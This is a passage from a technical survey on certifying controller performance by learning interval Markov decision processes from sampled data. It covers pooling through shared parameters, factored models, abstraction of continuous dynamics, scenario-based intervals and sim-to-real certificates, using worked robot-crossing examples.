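The paper's claim that it can reduce the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude comes from nine benchmark problems. For each problem, the team collected random runs from the initial state and used Hoeffding intervals for every transition to compute bounds on the value. They then applied all their improvements and looked for the smallest part of the same data that gave equally narrow bounds. The table shows five of the nine problems.

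| Model | Width of the bounds | Runs, old method | Runs, improved method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zeroconf_dl | 0.042 | 61,140 | 455 |
| zeroconf | 0.066 | 8,880 | 112 |
| pacman | 0.172 | 1,560 | 99 |
| wlan_dl | 0.914 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 |
| firewire_dl | 0.075 | 56,160 | 24,732 |

The savings ranged from a factor of 2 to 134 and exceeded 10 on six of the nine problems. The factor of 14 on wlan_dl has little practical value, because bounds 0.91 apart give almost no information about the system. The graph analysis took a few seconds at most and shortened the total running time on every model.

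These factors reflect both graph analysis and better intervals, and the paper does not separate the two effects for these runs. On the smaller wlan model, much of the gain probably comes from the intervals, because most random transitions have 16 equally likely next states, and Hoeffding intervals are especially wide in that case. A separate calculation counted the samples needed to learn transition probabilities to a fixed interval width. All the improvements together reduced that number by a factor of 1.75 on average when no property was specified. Skipping the transitions that a particular property does not need raised the average factor to 91, but a few models account for most of that, including one with a factor of 1,579.

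All of this requires the engineer to know the transition graph exactly. Suppose each "roam" also had a 5% chance of an unlisted breakdown and otherwise led to each cell equally often. The real chance of reaching the goal from the first cell would then be about 0.81, but the certificate would still be 0.906. More tries of "cross" would not reveal the mistake, and the engineer has no reason to collect data in the hall. Listing a transition that does not exist can be just as harmful, since the true value would be 0 if the robot could never reach the third cell.

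### Rewriting actions as yes-or-no questions

An engineer can replace any action that has many next states with a series of actions that have two. For "cross", the first question is whether the robot stayed in s (250 of 1,000 tries). If it did not, the second is whether it reached the goal (700 of 750). In general, number the next states 1 to k and write p₁, …, p_k for their probabilities. Question i asks whether the system moved to state i, given that it did not move to any earlier one. The answer is "yes" with probability

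p_i / (1 − p₁ − … − p_{i−1}).

Multiplying the probabilities of the answers along a path gives the original probabilities, so every policy keeps its value. The extra states in the rewritten model add no information to the data.

Each question needs only one interval, so "cross" now needs two instead of three. The order of the questions affects the certificate. Asking about staying first guarantees 0.910, while asking about the crash first guarantees 0.906, the same as with three separate intervals.

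*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) applies this rewriting to safe policy improvement, where an engineer has a fixed data set produced by an existing policy and wants a better policy without further experiments. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected discounted reward is at most ζ below the old policy's. This guarantee is only relative and does not establish how good either policy is.

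The team starts from an existing algorithm, SPIBB, which changes the old policy only for actions with more than N tries in the data and copies it everywhere else. With S states, A actions, discount factor γ and largest possible value V_max, the required N is

- standard analysis: C · ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ)
- after rewriting: C · ln(8·S²·A² / δ)

where C = 32·V_max² / (ζ²·(1 − γ)²). The factor 2^S comes from Weissman's L1 ball, because without further knowledge any of the S states could follow an action. It makes N grow linearly with the number of states. After rewriting, N grows only logarithmically. The rewriting appears only in the proof, so the engineer can run SPIBB unchanged with a smaller N.

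The following values of N are for four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1.

| States | Standard | After rewriting | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million | 34 |

Wienhöft and colleagues report a tenfold reduction in samples for around 100 states, but their formulas give that reduction only at about 250 states. A second version of their bound reduces the number of samples by roughly another quarter. It uses a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, so its guarantee depends on that prior.

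The formula may also be unreliable for actions with many next states. With these actions, one step of the system becomes many questions, and the formula has no term for how their errors add up or for the later questions having fewer than N answers.

Most data sets contain far too few samples to reach even the smaller numbers. In the experiments, the researchers therefore set N by hand for the standard method and calculated which N would give the same ζ after rewriting. On a 25-state grid world, the second version began to improve on the old policy with about half as much data as standard SPIBB. This shows faster learning, but the formal guarantee is too weak to be useful at such small values of N.

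### Pooling data through shared parameters

Suppose a warehouse has ten crossings with the same floor and the same kind of robot, and the engineer tries each one 1,000 times. If the engineer treats the crossings as unrelated, she must split the error budget across 30 intervals, and each crossing has a guaranteed value of 0.896. If the success, stay and crash probabilities are the same at every crossing, she can pool the 10,000 tries and needs only three intervals, which raises the guaranteed value to 0.925.

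Pooling requires identical probabilities, but often the probabilities differ and depend on the same few unknown quantities. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, study models in which every transition probability is a known function of unknown parameters. In one example, the chance that a Mars rover gets a message through depends on the reliability of its channels, with known weights for each position.

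A small case shows how their method works. A robot succeeds on a dry floor with probability θ₁, on a wet floor with probability θ₂ and on a half-wet floor with probability (θ₁ + θ₂)/2. The data give these intervals:

- dry: 0.6 to 0.8
- wet: 0.4 to 0.6
- half-wet: 0.65 to 0.75

The last interval implies that θ₁ + θ₂ is at least 1.3. Since θ₂ is at most 0.6, θ₁ must be at least 0.7, and since θ₁ is at most 0.8, θ₂ must be at least 0.5. Both intervals shrink by half without any new data. In the same way, the method can bound the probability of a transition that never occurred in the data.

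The confidence does not change, because if all the original intervals are correct, the true parameters lie in the region that the constraints define.

### Why the region is hard to use, and how to relax it

Now suppose the robot must cross a dry floor and then a wet one. With the original intervals, the guaranteed probability of success is 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24. If the same pair (θ₁, θ₂) from the region applies to both floors, the worst case is 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.40. In the region, θ₁ = 0.7 occurs only with θ₂ = 0.6.

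The value of 0.40 depends on a link between the two floors, so the set of models is not rectangular, and finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the set in ways that make it rectangular. Each of these relaxations still gives a valid lower bound:

- **Local:** Nature picks parameters from the region separately for each state and action. The solver must solve a linear program for each pair in every round of value iteration.
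- **Expression-wise:** The solver finds the smallest and largest value of each expression over the region. This takes two linear programs per expression, once, and produces an ordinary IMDP.
- **Parameter-wise:** The solver finds bounds for each parameter and computes the range of each expression from them. This takes only two linear programs per parameter.

All three relaxations give 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.35 for the two floors, but they differ in other cases. The local relaxation is never looser than the expression-wise one, and it can be tighter when an action has three or more next states whose probabilities share parameters. The parameter-wise relaxation is the loosest of the three and can be looser than the original intervals. For the half-wet floor, it allows a success probability of (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6, below the lower bound of 0.65 already obtained from the data.

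If an expression contains a product such as θ₁θ₂, the constraints are no longer linear. The solver replaces the product with a new variable z and adds four linear inequalities, known as a McCormick envelope. For example, if l₁ and l₂ are lower bounds on θ₁ and θ₂, expanding (θ₁ − l₁)(θ₂ − l₂) ≥ 0 gives z ≥ l₂θ₁ + l₁θ₂ − l₁l₂. The envelope contains every true product, so the resulting bounds remain valid.

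### Measured gains from shared parameters

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the relaxations on six kinds of models, with 100,000 random runs each and a confidence of 99.9%. They bounded the value of the policy that is optimal in the true model. The baseline already pools the data for identical expressions, so the improvement comes entirely from combining different expressions. The table shows the largest version of each of four models.

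| Model and quantity | Intervals with pooling | Expression-wise | Local |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mars rover, probability of success | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 | timed out |
| Aircraft, probability of no collision | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 | 0.769 to 0.838 |
| Betting game, expected coins | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Customer engagement, expected cost | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 | 41.3 to 43.8 |

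The rover model has 1.7 million states but only six parameters. The baseline learned almost nothing about it, while the expression-wise relaxation gave useful bounds in about the same time, roughly 38 minutes. On the aircraft model, the local relaxation gave slightly tighter bounds than the expression-wise relaxation, but it took 74 minutes instead of 15. The expression-wise relaxation is therefore the best default. It failed only on a model with 185,209 different expressions, where it ran out of time. The parameter-wise relaxation, which needs less computation, still narrowed the bounds on that model from 13–110 to 25.4–31.7.

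In further experiments, the team used the current model to guide sampling, and the tightest relaxation needed up to ten times fewer runs than the baseline for the same guarantee. These experiments combine Clopper-Pearson intervals, which assume a fixed sample size, with sampling that depends on earlier results, so the gap described in the section on stopping also applies to their stated confidence.

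### When the assumed parameters are wrong

Wrong expressions can sometimes be detected because they make the region empty. If the engineer's expressions are correct, the region is empty with probability at most δ, so an empty region is evidence against them. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend going back to the original intervals in that case.

A wrong model can also leave a non-empty region that excludes the true probabilities. This is a particular risk with pooling. Suppose one crossing succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, and the engineer pools equal numbers of tries from each. The observed frequency will be near 70%, and with enough data the interval around it will exclude both true values. Falling back on intervals is also unsafe if they were computed from wrongly pooled data. Comparing the two crossings before pooling their data would reveal the difference.

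### Learning components separately

Many large models describe several components that change state at the same time, such as two aircraft or a network of computers. In a factored MDP, the state lists each component's state, and the probability of a joint transition is the product of the components' transition probabilities. Each component's probabilities may depend on the action and on the current states of a few other components. For example, a computer may be more likely to fail when a neighbor is down.

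Two robots at separate crossings can each arrive, stay or crash. A joint step has nine possible outcomes, but the engineer needs only three intervals per robot, or three in total if the robots are identical. Sharing samples across joint states saves even more. If the second robot can be in any of 100 places, the full model has 100 joint states in which the first robot is in state s, and each needs its own samples. When the first robot's behavior does not depend on the second robot's position, samples from all 100 joint states count towards the same intervals.

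In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) split the error budget over the component probabilities and then search for a policy that is robust for the combined system. Combining the components makes the problem harder because the products of all allowed component distributions do not form an interval set, or even a convex one. The exact worst case always combines corners of the components' sets, but there can be exponentially many corners.

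A simple relaxation, used by the PRISM tool, multiplies the components' lower bounds together and their upper bounds together. This allows joint distributions that no pair of independent components can produce. Suppose one component succeeds with probability 0.2 to 0.6 and another with probability 0.1 to 0.3. The chance that exactly one succeeds is at least 0.26, but the multiplied bounds guarantee only 0.18. McCormick envelopes recover the 0.26 bound when each component's probabilities are required to sum to 1.

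On seven models with up to 262,144 states, the McCormick bounds matched the exact ones to the reported precision, and the multiplied bounds were 8% to 36% looser. On the aircraft model, the exact method took 42 minutes, McCormick 44 seconds and multiplied bounds 6 seconds.

In the learning experiments, the team measured how many runs each factored method needed to match what ordinary learning on the full aircraft model guaranteed after a million runs:

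- L1 balls: 300,000
- multiplied bounds: 100,000
- McCormick envelopes: 60,000

Factoring reduces the number of samples needed more than it reduces the computation. Value iteration still visits every joint state, and the number of McCormick constraints still grows with the number of joint next states, so adding components soon makes the model too large to solve, even with enough data.

The certificate also depends on the components being independent. Suppose two robots each crash in 5% of tries, always together because the same power failure stops both. With a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 0.069 for each robot, the factored model guarantees that at least one avoids a crash with probability 1 − 0.069² ≈ 0.995. The true probability is 0.95. More data would increase the error, because each robot's bound would approach the correct value of 0.05 and the guarantee would rise towards 0.9975. The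 engineer can detect the problem only by counting joint outcomes, such as how often both robots crash in the same step.

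## How are intervals learned for systems with continuous states?

The methods so far count how often an action leads from one state to another. A drone's position or a room's temperature is a real number, so the system almost never returns to exactly the same state, and the counts would never build up. Engineers therefore use abstraction, which divides the range of possible states into finitely many regions and makes each region one state of an IMDP.

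### Regions as states

State s in the crossing example could be such a region. Suppose it is a strip one metre wide, and the engineer made all 1,000 tries from its centre line. A robot that starts near the edge may have slightly different transition probabilities. Each interval must therefore cover the transition probability from every starting point in the strip, as well as allow for sampling error.

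Bounding this difference takes some knowledge of how the robot moves. Suppose that, under the same disturbance, starting positions 10 cm apart lead to end positions at most 2 cm apart. No point of the strip is more than 50 cm from the centre line, so a different start would have moved each recorded end position by at most 10 cm. The engineer checks which tries ended that close to a border:

- 20 of the 700 arrivals could have been stays.
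- 20 of the 250 stays could have been arrivals, and 10 others could have been crashes.
- 10 of the 50 crashes could have been stays.

For the lower end of the goal interval, the engineer counts only the 680 tries that would have reached the goal from anywhere in the strip, and for the upper end of the crash interval, all 60 tries that could have ended in a crash. The Clopper-Pearson bounds are then 0.643 and 0.080, and the robust value falls from 0.906 to 0.889. More tries from the centre line could raise it only to 0.68/0.74 = 0.919, while the estimate from the centre is 0.933. The gap between 0.919 and 0.933 comes from grouping the starting points, and only narrower regions can reduce it.

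### When the guarantee carries over

A policy for the IMDP chooses an action for each region. To run it on the real system, a controller measures the exact state, finds the region that contains it, and applies a control input that carries out the chosen action. The real system's satisfaction probability is at least the robust value if three conditions hold. First, all points of a region must have the same labels, so no region may lie partly inside the goal. Second, the controller must be able to carry out the chosen action from every point of the region. Third, from every point, the true probabilities of reaching the next regions must lie within the IMDP's intervals for that action.

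The argument already given for a nature that changes the probabilities from visit to visit also proves the result for reach-avoid properties. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) states the result for any requirement on the sequence of labels.

Here nature must be allowed to choose a new distribution at every visit. The robot enters the strip at a different point each time, so its transition probabilities change from visit to visit even though the physics stays the same. A single MDP inside the intervals may not describe the robot's behavior.

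The grid can cover only a bounded part of the state space. These methods add a state for everything outside the grid and count leaving the grid as failure, which can only lower the bound.

### Known dynamics, unknown noise

The lumping error disappears if the controller can cancel the effect of the starting position. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, do this for systems of the form

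x′ = A·x + B·u + q + w,

where x is the state, u the control input and q a known disturbance. The matrices A and B are known. The noise w has an unknown distribution, which stays the same over time, and its values at different steps are independent.

Each action has a target point d. The controller computes the input that would take the system to d without noise, so the next state is d + w from any starting point, where w is the noise. An action is available in a region only if the controller can aim at d from every point there without exceeding the input limits. For example, a robot on a track might move by u + w, where the control input u is between −2 and 2 metres. It can aim at the 5-metre mark from anywhere between 3 and 7 metres, and its chance of ending in a given region is the same from all those points.

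This requires as many independent inputs as the state has dimensions. A drone with a position, a velocity and a single thrust input has two state dimensions but only one input. Combining two time steps into one gives the controller two inputs, which is enough.

The same noise samples are used for every region and action. If three samples of w are −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the robot would have ended at 4.7, 5.1 and 5.4 metres when aiming at 5 metres, and at 8.7, 9.1 and 9.4 metres when aiming at 9 metres. Sharing samples makes the resulting intervals depend on one another, but the union bound holds for dependent intervals too.

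The number of samples needed for a given interval width therefore grows with the number of intervals only because the error budget is divided among them. On a uniform grid with one action aimed at the centre of each region, a transition probability depends only on where the next region lies relative to the target, so a 40 by 40 grid has at most 79² + 1,600 = 7,841 different intervals. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives all of them a width of 0.02 after about 63,000 noise samples in total. An 80 by 80 grid has four times as many regions but needs about 70,000 samples, only 11% more.

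A tight bound on the policy's value requires more samples. The number needed for a given precision of the value grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible next states, and noise that spreads over 10 regions of the coarse grid spreads over about 40 of the finer one.

### The scenario approach

Badings and colleagues turned noise samples into intervals using the scenario approach, a theory of optimization problems whose constraints come from random samples. The theory bounds the probability that the solution violates the constraint from a new sample.

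Here the optimization problem is to find the smallest scaled copy of a region that contains all N sampled end positions. The method removes the sample on the copy's boundary, shrinks the copy to fit the rest, and repeats. Once it has discarded all N_out samples that lie outside the region, the copy fits inside the region, so a lower bound on the copy's probability also holds for the region. If it discards one sample fewer, the copy contains the region, so an upper bound on the copy's probability also holds for the region.

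The theory assumes a fixed number of discards, but N_out depends on the data. The proof therefore splits the error budget over N possible numbers of discards. The lower end p of the interval is the solution of

δ_T/(2N) = Σ C(N, i) · (1 − p)^i · p^(N−i), with i running from 0 to N_out.

The right-hand side is the probability that at most N_out samples miss the region, so the equation is the Clopper-Pearson equation with δ_T/N in place of δ_T. The same holds for the upper end. The division by N is unnecessary, because the region is fixed before sampling and the number of samples inside it is an ordinary count of successes.

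The scenario intervals give a robust value of about 0.88 for the crossing when starting points are ignored, compared with 0.906 for Clopper-Pearson and 0.868 for Hoeffding. The original paper found that Hoeffding's inequality gave slightly narrower intervals than the scenario approach for frequencies near 1/2, but this advantage disappears without the division by N. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) adopted Clopper-Pearson intervals and credited the improvement to Meggendorfer and colleagues.

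The 2023 method has a more serious problem with regions that contain no samples. It assigns them probability zero, although its formula gives a positive upper bound and, under Gaussian noise, every region has a positive probability. Deleting unobserved transitions breaks the guarantee if any of them exists, for example if a rare gust missing from the samples would crash the drone. The same rule makes the models stable in the sense of Bahmani and colleagues, since a region with at least one sample gets a positive lower bound and every other region gets zero.

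### Uncertain model parameters

Engineers often know the form of the dynamics but not the value of every parameter. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) consider a drone whose mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. They assign no probabilities to the possible masses and require the guarantee to hold for every mass in that range.

The controller steers toward its target as if the mass were 1 kg. For each noise sample, the method computes a box that contains every end position possible under the allowed masses. It then counts the boxes that lie entirely inside a region and uses the scenario approach to get the lower end of the interval. For the upper end, it counts the boxes that touch the region and uses Hoeffding's inequality. Using Clopper-Pearson instead would tighten both ends.

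With 20,000 noise samples and a grid of 24 by 20 regions, the drone problem took about three seconds. The team compared the certified bound for each starting region with the success rate in simulation. When they ignored the uncertainty in the mass and the true mass was at the edge of its range, the bound was too high for 6% of the starting regions. When they used the boxes to account for that uncertainty, the bound held for every starting region, even for masses somewhat outside the assumed range.

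The published confidence calculation counts one interval for each pair of action and next region. But the boxes also depend on the starting region, because an error in the mass matters more at some speeds than at others. With 480 regions and 480 actions, counting every starting region separately would widen the Hoeffding margin by about 18%.

### Unknown dynamics

If the dynamics are unknown, the controller cannot aim the system at a particular point, and the experimenter cannot separate the effect of the noise from that of the dynamics. The method of Nazeri and colleagues needs only records of a state, the input applied there and the next state, together with a Lipschitz constant L. Under the same input and noise, two states a distance r apart lead to next states at most L·r apart. In the strip example, L was 0.2.

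Some assumption of this kind is necessary because a pothole between two tested starting points could otherwise change the outcome completely, and no finite number of tests could rule that out. Engineers can derive L from worst-case physical reasoning, but estimating it from data requires further assumptions about how smooth the dynamics are.

The method puts a box around each observed next state, large enough to cover the next state from any other starting point in the region. For each possible next region, it then counts the boxes that lie inside it and the boxes that touch it, as before, and computes Clopper-Pearson intervals from these counts.

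Every region needs its own data for every input. In the experiment, a car had to reach a goal in a two-dimensional maze, with 144 regions and 121 possible inputs. The team divided each region into nine smaller cells, called voxels, so 200 million samples provided only about 1,275 for each combination of voxel and input. Building the model took 72 minutes, and computing the policy took less than a second.

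The stated confidence of 95% is too high. The calculation splits the error budget over 10,000 transitions, but each transition combines intervals from nine voxels. The method also picks the input for each voxel by comparing the lower bounds of all 121 inputs, so an input can be chosen because its samples happened to be favorable. A valid error budget has to cover all of the roughly 23 million intervals compared, which would take about 60% more samples to keep the same widths.

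The model has 8,199 transitions, or about ten per available action. The Clopper-Pearson formula gives all 145 possible next states a positive upper bound, which would mean 145 transitions per action. The experiment therefore apparently left out the next states that no box touched, as the 2023 method did.

### A sound treatment of unseen regions

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) turns this approach into a general tool and corrects how it treats unseen regions. For each region and input, the tool draws a small batch of samples from a simulator and finds the smallest box that covers the possible end positions. Only regions that overlap this box become next states. The tool then uses a second, independent batch to compute an interval for the probability of reaching each of these regions, and one more for the probability of ending anywhere else, which counts as failure. This is the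 "anything else" outcome that the engineer could add to the crossing. The second batch must be independent because the first determines which regions get intervals.

The allowance for unseen outcomes can account for the entire gap between the bound and the true value. In one test problem, a controller must keep two temperatures in a safe range for 15 steps, and none of 1,000 simulated runs failed. With 1,000 samples per region and input and a confidence of 99.9%, the probability of an outcome that never occurred could still be as high as 0.01741 per step. Over 15 steps, this alone reduces the guarantee to (1 − 0.01741)^15 = 0.768, which is the bound the tool reports.

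This allowance shrinks as 1/N, faster than the 1/√N of an ordinary interval. In a problem where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the bound rose from 0.055 with 1,000 samples per region and input to 0.770 with 10,000 and 0.974 with 100,000. Reaching 0.974 required about 75 billion simulated steps, which a computer can produce in 17 minutes but which could not be collected from a physical car.

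### How fine should the regions be?

Smaller regions reduce the lumping error because the starting points in each region are closer together. They also make more actions available when the controller has to aim at a target, because a smaller region fits more easily inside the set of points from which the target is in range.

The model grows quickly as the grid gets finer. In a temperature control problem, Badings and colleagues refined the grid for one room from 15 by 25 regions to 70 by 100. The number of regions rose 19-fold, but the number of transitions rose about 800-fold, from 100,994 to 81.8 million, because each region had more available actions and each action could lead to more regions. The running time rose from 6 seconds to 8 minutes, and the guaranteed probabilities improved.

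A finer grid does not always tighten the individual intervals. If L is 1 or more, the box around an end position is at least as wide as the region the system started from, so it cannot fit strictly inside another region of the same size, however fine the grid is. The car in the maze has L = 1, because shifting its start by 10 cm shifts its end by 10 cm. Without voxels, no transition between equal-sized regions could have a useful lower bound, which explains why Nazeri and colleagues got only trivial guarantees in that case. Voxels divide the starting region but leave the target regions unchanged. With three voxels per side, the boxes are a third as wide, and many of them fit inside a target region.

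Regions can also be too small for the amount of data. One of the 2026 test problems divides a single temperature into 1,001 regions, and each action has about 370 possible next states. If these were all equally likely, nature could still move about 0.18 of the probability at every step, even with 100,000 samples. The certified bound for this problem was 0.000.

Badings and colleagues address this with a two-layer IMDP, which groups neighboring regions into blocks and adds an interval for the probability of reaching each block. This interval prevents the probabilities of all the regions in a block from being at their upper ends at once. A box that straddles two regions may also lie entirely inside one block, so the method also reduces the lumping error. On the same problem, with the same number of samples, the bound rose from 0.000 to 0.738. On most of the other problems the gain was a few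 percent or less, and on some the bound fell by about 0.001, because the block intervals use up part of the error budget.

### The cost of each dimension

A grid with r regions along each of n dimensions has rⁿ regions. Three of the 2026 temperature problems use 12 regions per dimension, so comparing them shows the effect of adding dimensions. The last two columns give the certified bounds for 1,000 and 100,000 samples per region and input.

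| Dimensions | Regions | Next states per action | Transitions | Bound, 1,000 | Bound, 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 144 | 37 | 21,300 | 0.768 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 217 | 3.0 million | 0.712 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 1,297 | 430 million | 0.617 | 0.995 |

Each added dimension multiplies the number of transitions by about 140, because there are 12 times as many regions, about 6 times as many next states per action and twice as many inputs. At this rate, a fifth dimension would bring the total to about 62 billion. The bounds fall only slightly as dimensions are added, so the obstacle is the size of the model and the data set. The four-dimensional model with 100,000 samples per region and input used 33 billion samples.

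The tool's experiments covered problems with up to four dimensions. The two-dimensional hill problem had the most states, about 250,000, and the four-dimensional problem had the most transitions, 436 million in its two-layer version. These models ran on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. The 2023 method for known linear dynamics also handled hundreds of millions of transitions. With uncertain parameters, the largest undivided problem was a model of anesthetic concentrations in a patient, with three dimensions and 8,000 regions.

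Larger systems have to be split into parts. Badings and colleagues controlled a five-room building with ten dimensions, a room temperature and a radiator temperature for each room. Even their coarsest grid would have 375⁵, or about 7 trillion, regions for the whole building, and a version with two rooms ran out of memory. They instead built a separate two-dimensional model for each room and treated the heat from neighboring rooms as an unknown disturbance. Since every room must stay between 18.5 and 23.5 °C, neighbors can differ by at most 5 °C, which limits the disturbance. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of rooms, but each room's controller has to allow for the worst possible disturbance from neighboring rooms at every step.

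## What does the certificate say about the deployed system?

With Hoeffding intervals, the complete certificate for the crossing is that a robot that starts in s and always plays "cross" reaches the goal without crashing with probability at least 0.868, and that the method used to compute this bound gives a true bound in at least 95% of experiments with 1,000 tries, whatever the transition probabilities are.

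### Two probabilities that do not multiply

After the experiment, the bound is either true or false for all future runs. If it is true, at least 868 of every 1,000 runs reach the goal on average. The 5% is the chance of drawing a misleading data set.

Calculating the next run's probability of success from the data requires a prior distribution over the possible true success probabilities, which these methods avoid. Multiplying the 0.95 confidence level by the 0.868 bound therefore does not show that the next run succeeds with probability at least 0.825. If the true success probability were 0.5, an experiment would almost never give a bound of 0.868, but if one did, the next run would still have only a 0.5 probability of success.

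The product, 0.825, can also be too pessimistic when applied to repeated runs. Ten runs all depend on the same data set, so with the same 95% confidence, they all succeed with probability at least 0.868¹⁰ ≈ 0.24. Raising 0.825 to the tenth power gives only 0.15 because it counts the risk of a bad data set ten times. One confidence level also covers every starting state at once, because they all share the same data set, as Schnitzer and colleagues explain for factored models.

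The confidence weakens when someone selects among certificates from separate experiments. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 robot designs, each with its own data, and every design succeeds with probability 0.84. If the firm deploys the designs whose certified bound is above 0.84, up to 50 may pass on average, all with false certificates. Dividing δ by 1,000 would keep the chance of any false certificate below 5%. Choosing among policies inside one learned model doesn't need this correction, as explained earlier.

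### Hidden state and changing probabilities

Counting treats every try from s as a draw from the same distribution. This assumption, the Markov property, fails if the recorded state leaves out something that affects the next step. Suppose the engineer made all 1,000 tries from a fresh start, but a robot recorded as staying in s has slid halfway off the track. From there, each further try reaches the goal with probability 0.2 and crashes with probability 0.3, so the robot eventually succeeds with probability 0.4. A whole run then succeeds with probability 0.70 + 0.25 · 0.4 = 0.80, below the certified 0.868. A million fresh starts would widen the gap by pushing the certified value towards 0.933. Fixing this requires a separate "off the track" state with its own counts, and a sensor that can detect when the robot is in it.

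The probabilities must also stay the same while the engineer collects the data. Suppose the tyres were wearing out, so that 10 of the 50 crashes fell in the first 500 tries and 40 in the last 500. The crash probability is now about 0.08, which lies outside the Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.035 to 0.069. If the number of stays was the same in both halves, the current chance of success is 335/375 = 0.893, and the certificate of 0.906 is false. The Hoeffding bound of 0.868 still holds, but only because it is looser, and further wear would make it false too. Comparing the two halves of the data would reveal the change.

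The bound for a reach-avoid property still holds if the probabilities change but stay inside the intervals. An engineer who knows that wear will shift at most 0.03 of the probability from goal to crash can therefore widen both intervals by that amount, which lowers the Clopper-Pearson certificate from 0.906 to 0.634/0.733 = 0.865. Without such a limit, no certificate from old data covers the changed system. Linearly updated intervals would adapt to the change, but they carry no guarantee even for a system that stays the same.

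### Samples from a simulator

A certificate computed from simulator samples applies to the simulator, not necessarily to the deployed system. Suppose the 1,000 tries were simulated, and on the real floor the probabilities are 0.63 for the goal, 0.25 for staying and 0.12 for a crash. The real chance of success is then 0.63/0.75 = 0.84. The table shows how the Hoeffding certificate changes as the engineer simulates more tries with the same frequencies.

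| Simulated tries | Crash interval | Certified value | Real value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.001 to 0.099 | 0.868 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.035 to 0.065 | 0.913 | 0.84 |
| 100,000 | 0.045 to 0.055 | 0.927 | 0.84 |

The real crash probability of 0.12 is outside the interval in every row, so the real system is not in the learned set and the proof no longer applies. A bound can still be true without the proof, but at this crash probability, the bound of 0.868 is false for every goal probability below 0.789, and the whole learned interval for the goal lies below that value.

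*SPiDR* (2025), a method for transferring policies from simulators to real robots, bounds the distance between simulated and real transitions. The bound has terms for sampling error, which shrink as 1/√n and 1/n with the number of samples n, and a term for model mismatch, which does not depend on n. An interval model can include a mismatch term if the engineer can show that no simulated probability is off by more than, say, 0.07. Widening the intervals by 0.07 after 100,000 simulated tries gives a true certificate of 0.833. Unlimited simulation could raise it only to 0.84.

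The value 0.07 needs to be justified. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) estimates the gap as a function of the state and the control input, and gives a bound on it that holds with a stated confidence. The total allowed probability of error must then be split between this bound and the intervals.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) needs no assumption about the gap between simulation and reality. It certifies the average result of a robot test with a betting argument like the one behind confidence sequences. Before each real trial, a bank of simulators predicts the outcome, and these predictions set an imaginary gambler's stake. Simulators that have predicted well get more weight. Only the real outcome changes the gambler's capital, so a bad simulator leads to worse bets and a wider interval but does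 not invalidate the confidence level. In the experiments, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of earlier methods, and 32% narrower with at most 30 real trials. The method certifies one policy's average performance and does not yield a model that could be used for other policies.

### Labels that miss what matters

The certificate concerns the labels "goal" and "crash", which someone chose. If a sensor at the far side records an arrival whenever the robot crosses a line, and the robot had spilled its load in 100 of the 700 arrivals, the share of useful deliveries is 600/750 = 0.80. More data would tighten the bound on the probability of crossing the line, not on the probability of a useful delivery.

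A formula can also leave out a requirement, such as a time limit. Reaching the goal "eventually" includes arriving after twenty tries, but the certified value for arriving within two tries was only 0.814.

The conditions from earlier sections also still apply. The engineer must know the support or allow for unseen next states, and the intervals for a region must cover every position in it.

### One policy for many environments

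A drone flies in different wind each day, so its transition probabilities stay fixed within a day but change between days. Widening the intervals to cover every possible wind would often give a bound too low to be useful. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, instead treat the environment as a random draw. Parameters such as wind strength determine the transition probabilities and follow an unknown distribution. The engineer can only draw environments and record runs in each, without seeing the parameters.

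The method has four steps:

1. Draw a set of environments and split it into a training set and a verification set.
2. Use the training set to find one policy for all environments.
3. In each verification environment, learn an IMDP that contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − γ, and compute the policy's robust value in it.
4. Take the lowest of these values as the certified performance, and bound the risk, which is the probability that the policy performs worse than this in a new environment.

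If the policy's exact value in each environment were known, the last step would be simple. The probability that N draws all miss the worst fraction ε of environments is (1 − ε)^N, so with N = 300 and 99% confidence, the risk is at most 0.0152.

The learned values are only lower bounds, and each may be wrong with probability γ. For γ = 0.0001, all 300 are right with probability 0.970, which is too low for an overall confidence of 99%. The theorem therefore requires only K of the N bounds to be right. The risk bound ε is the solution of

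Σ C(N, i) · (1 − γ)^i · γ^(N−i) − (1 − η) = Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where i runs from K to N on the left and from 0 to N − K on the right, and 1 − η is the overall confidence. The left side is the error budget that remains after allowing for too many wrong bounds. The right side is the probability that at most N − K of the N environments belong to the worst fraction ε. With K = 299, the solution is 0.022. The paper reports 0.027, which is valid but slightly looser than necessary.

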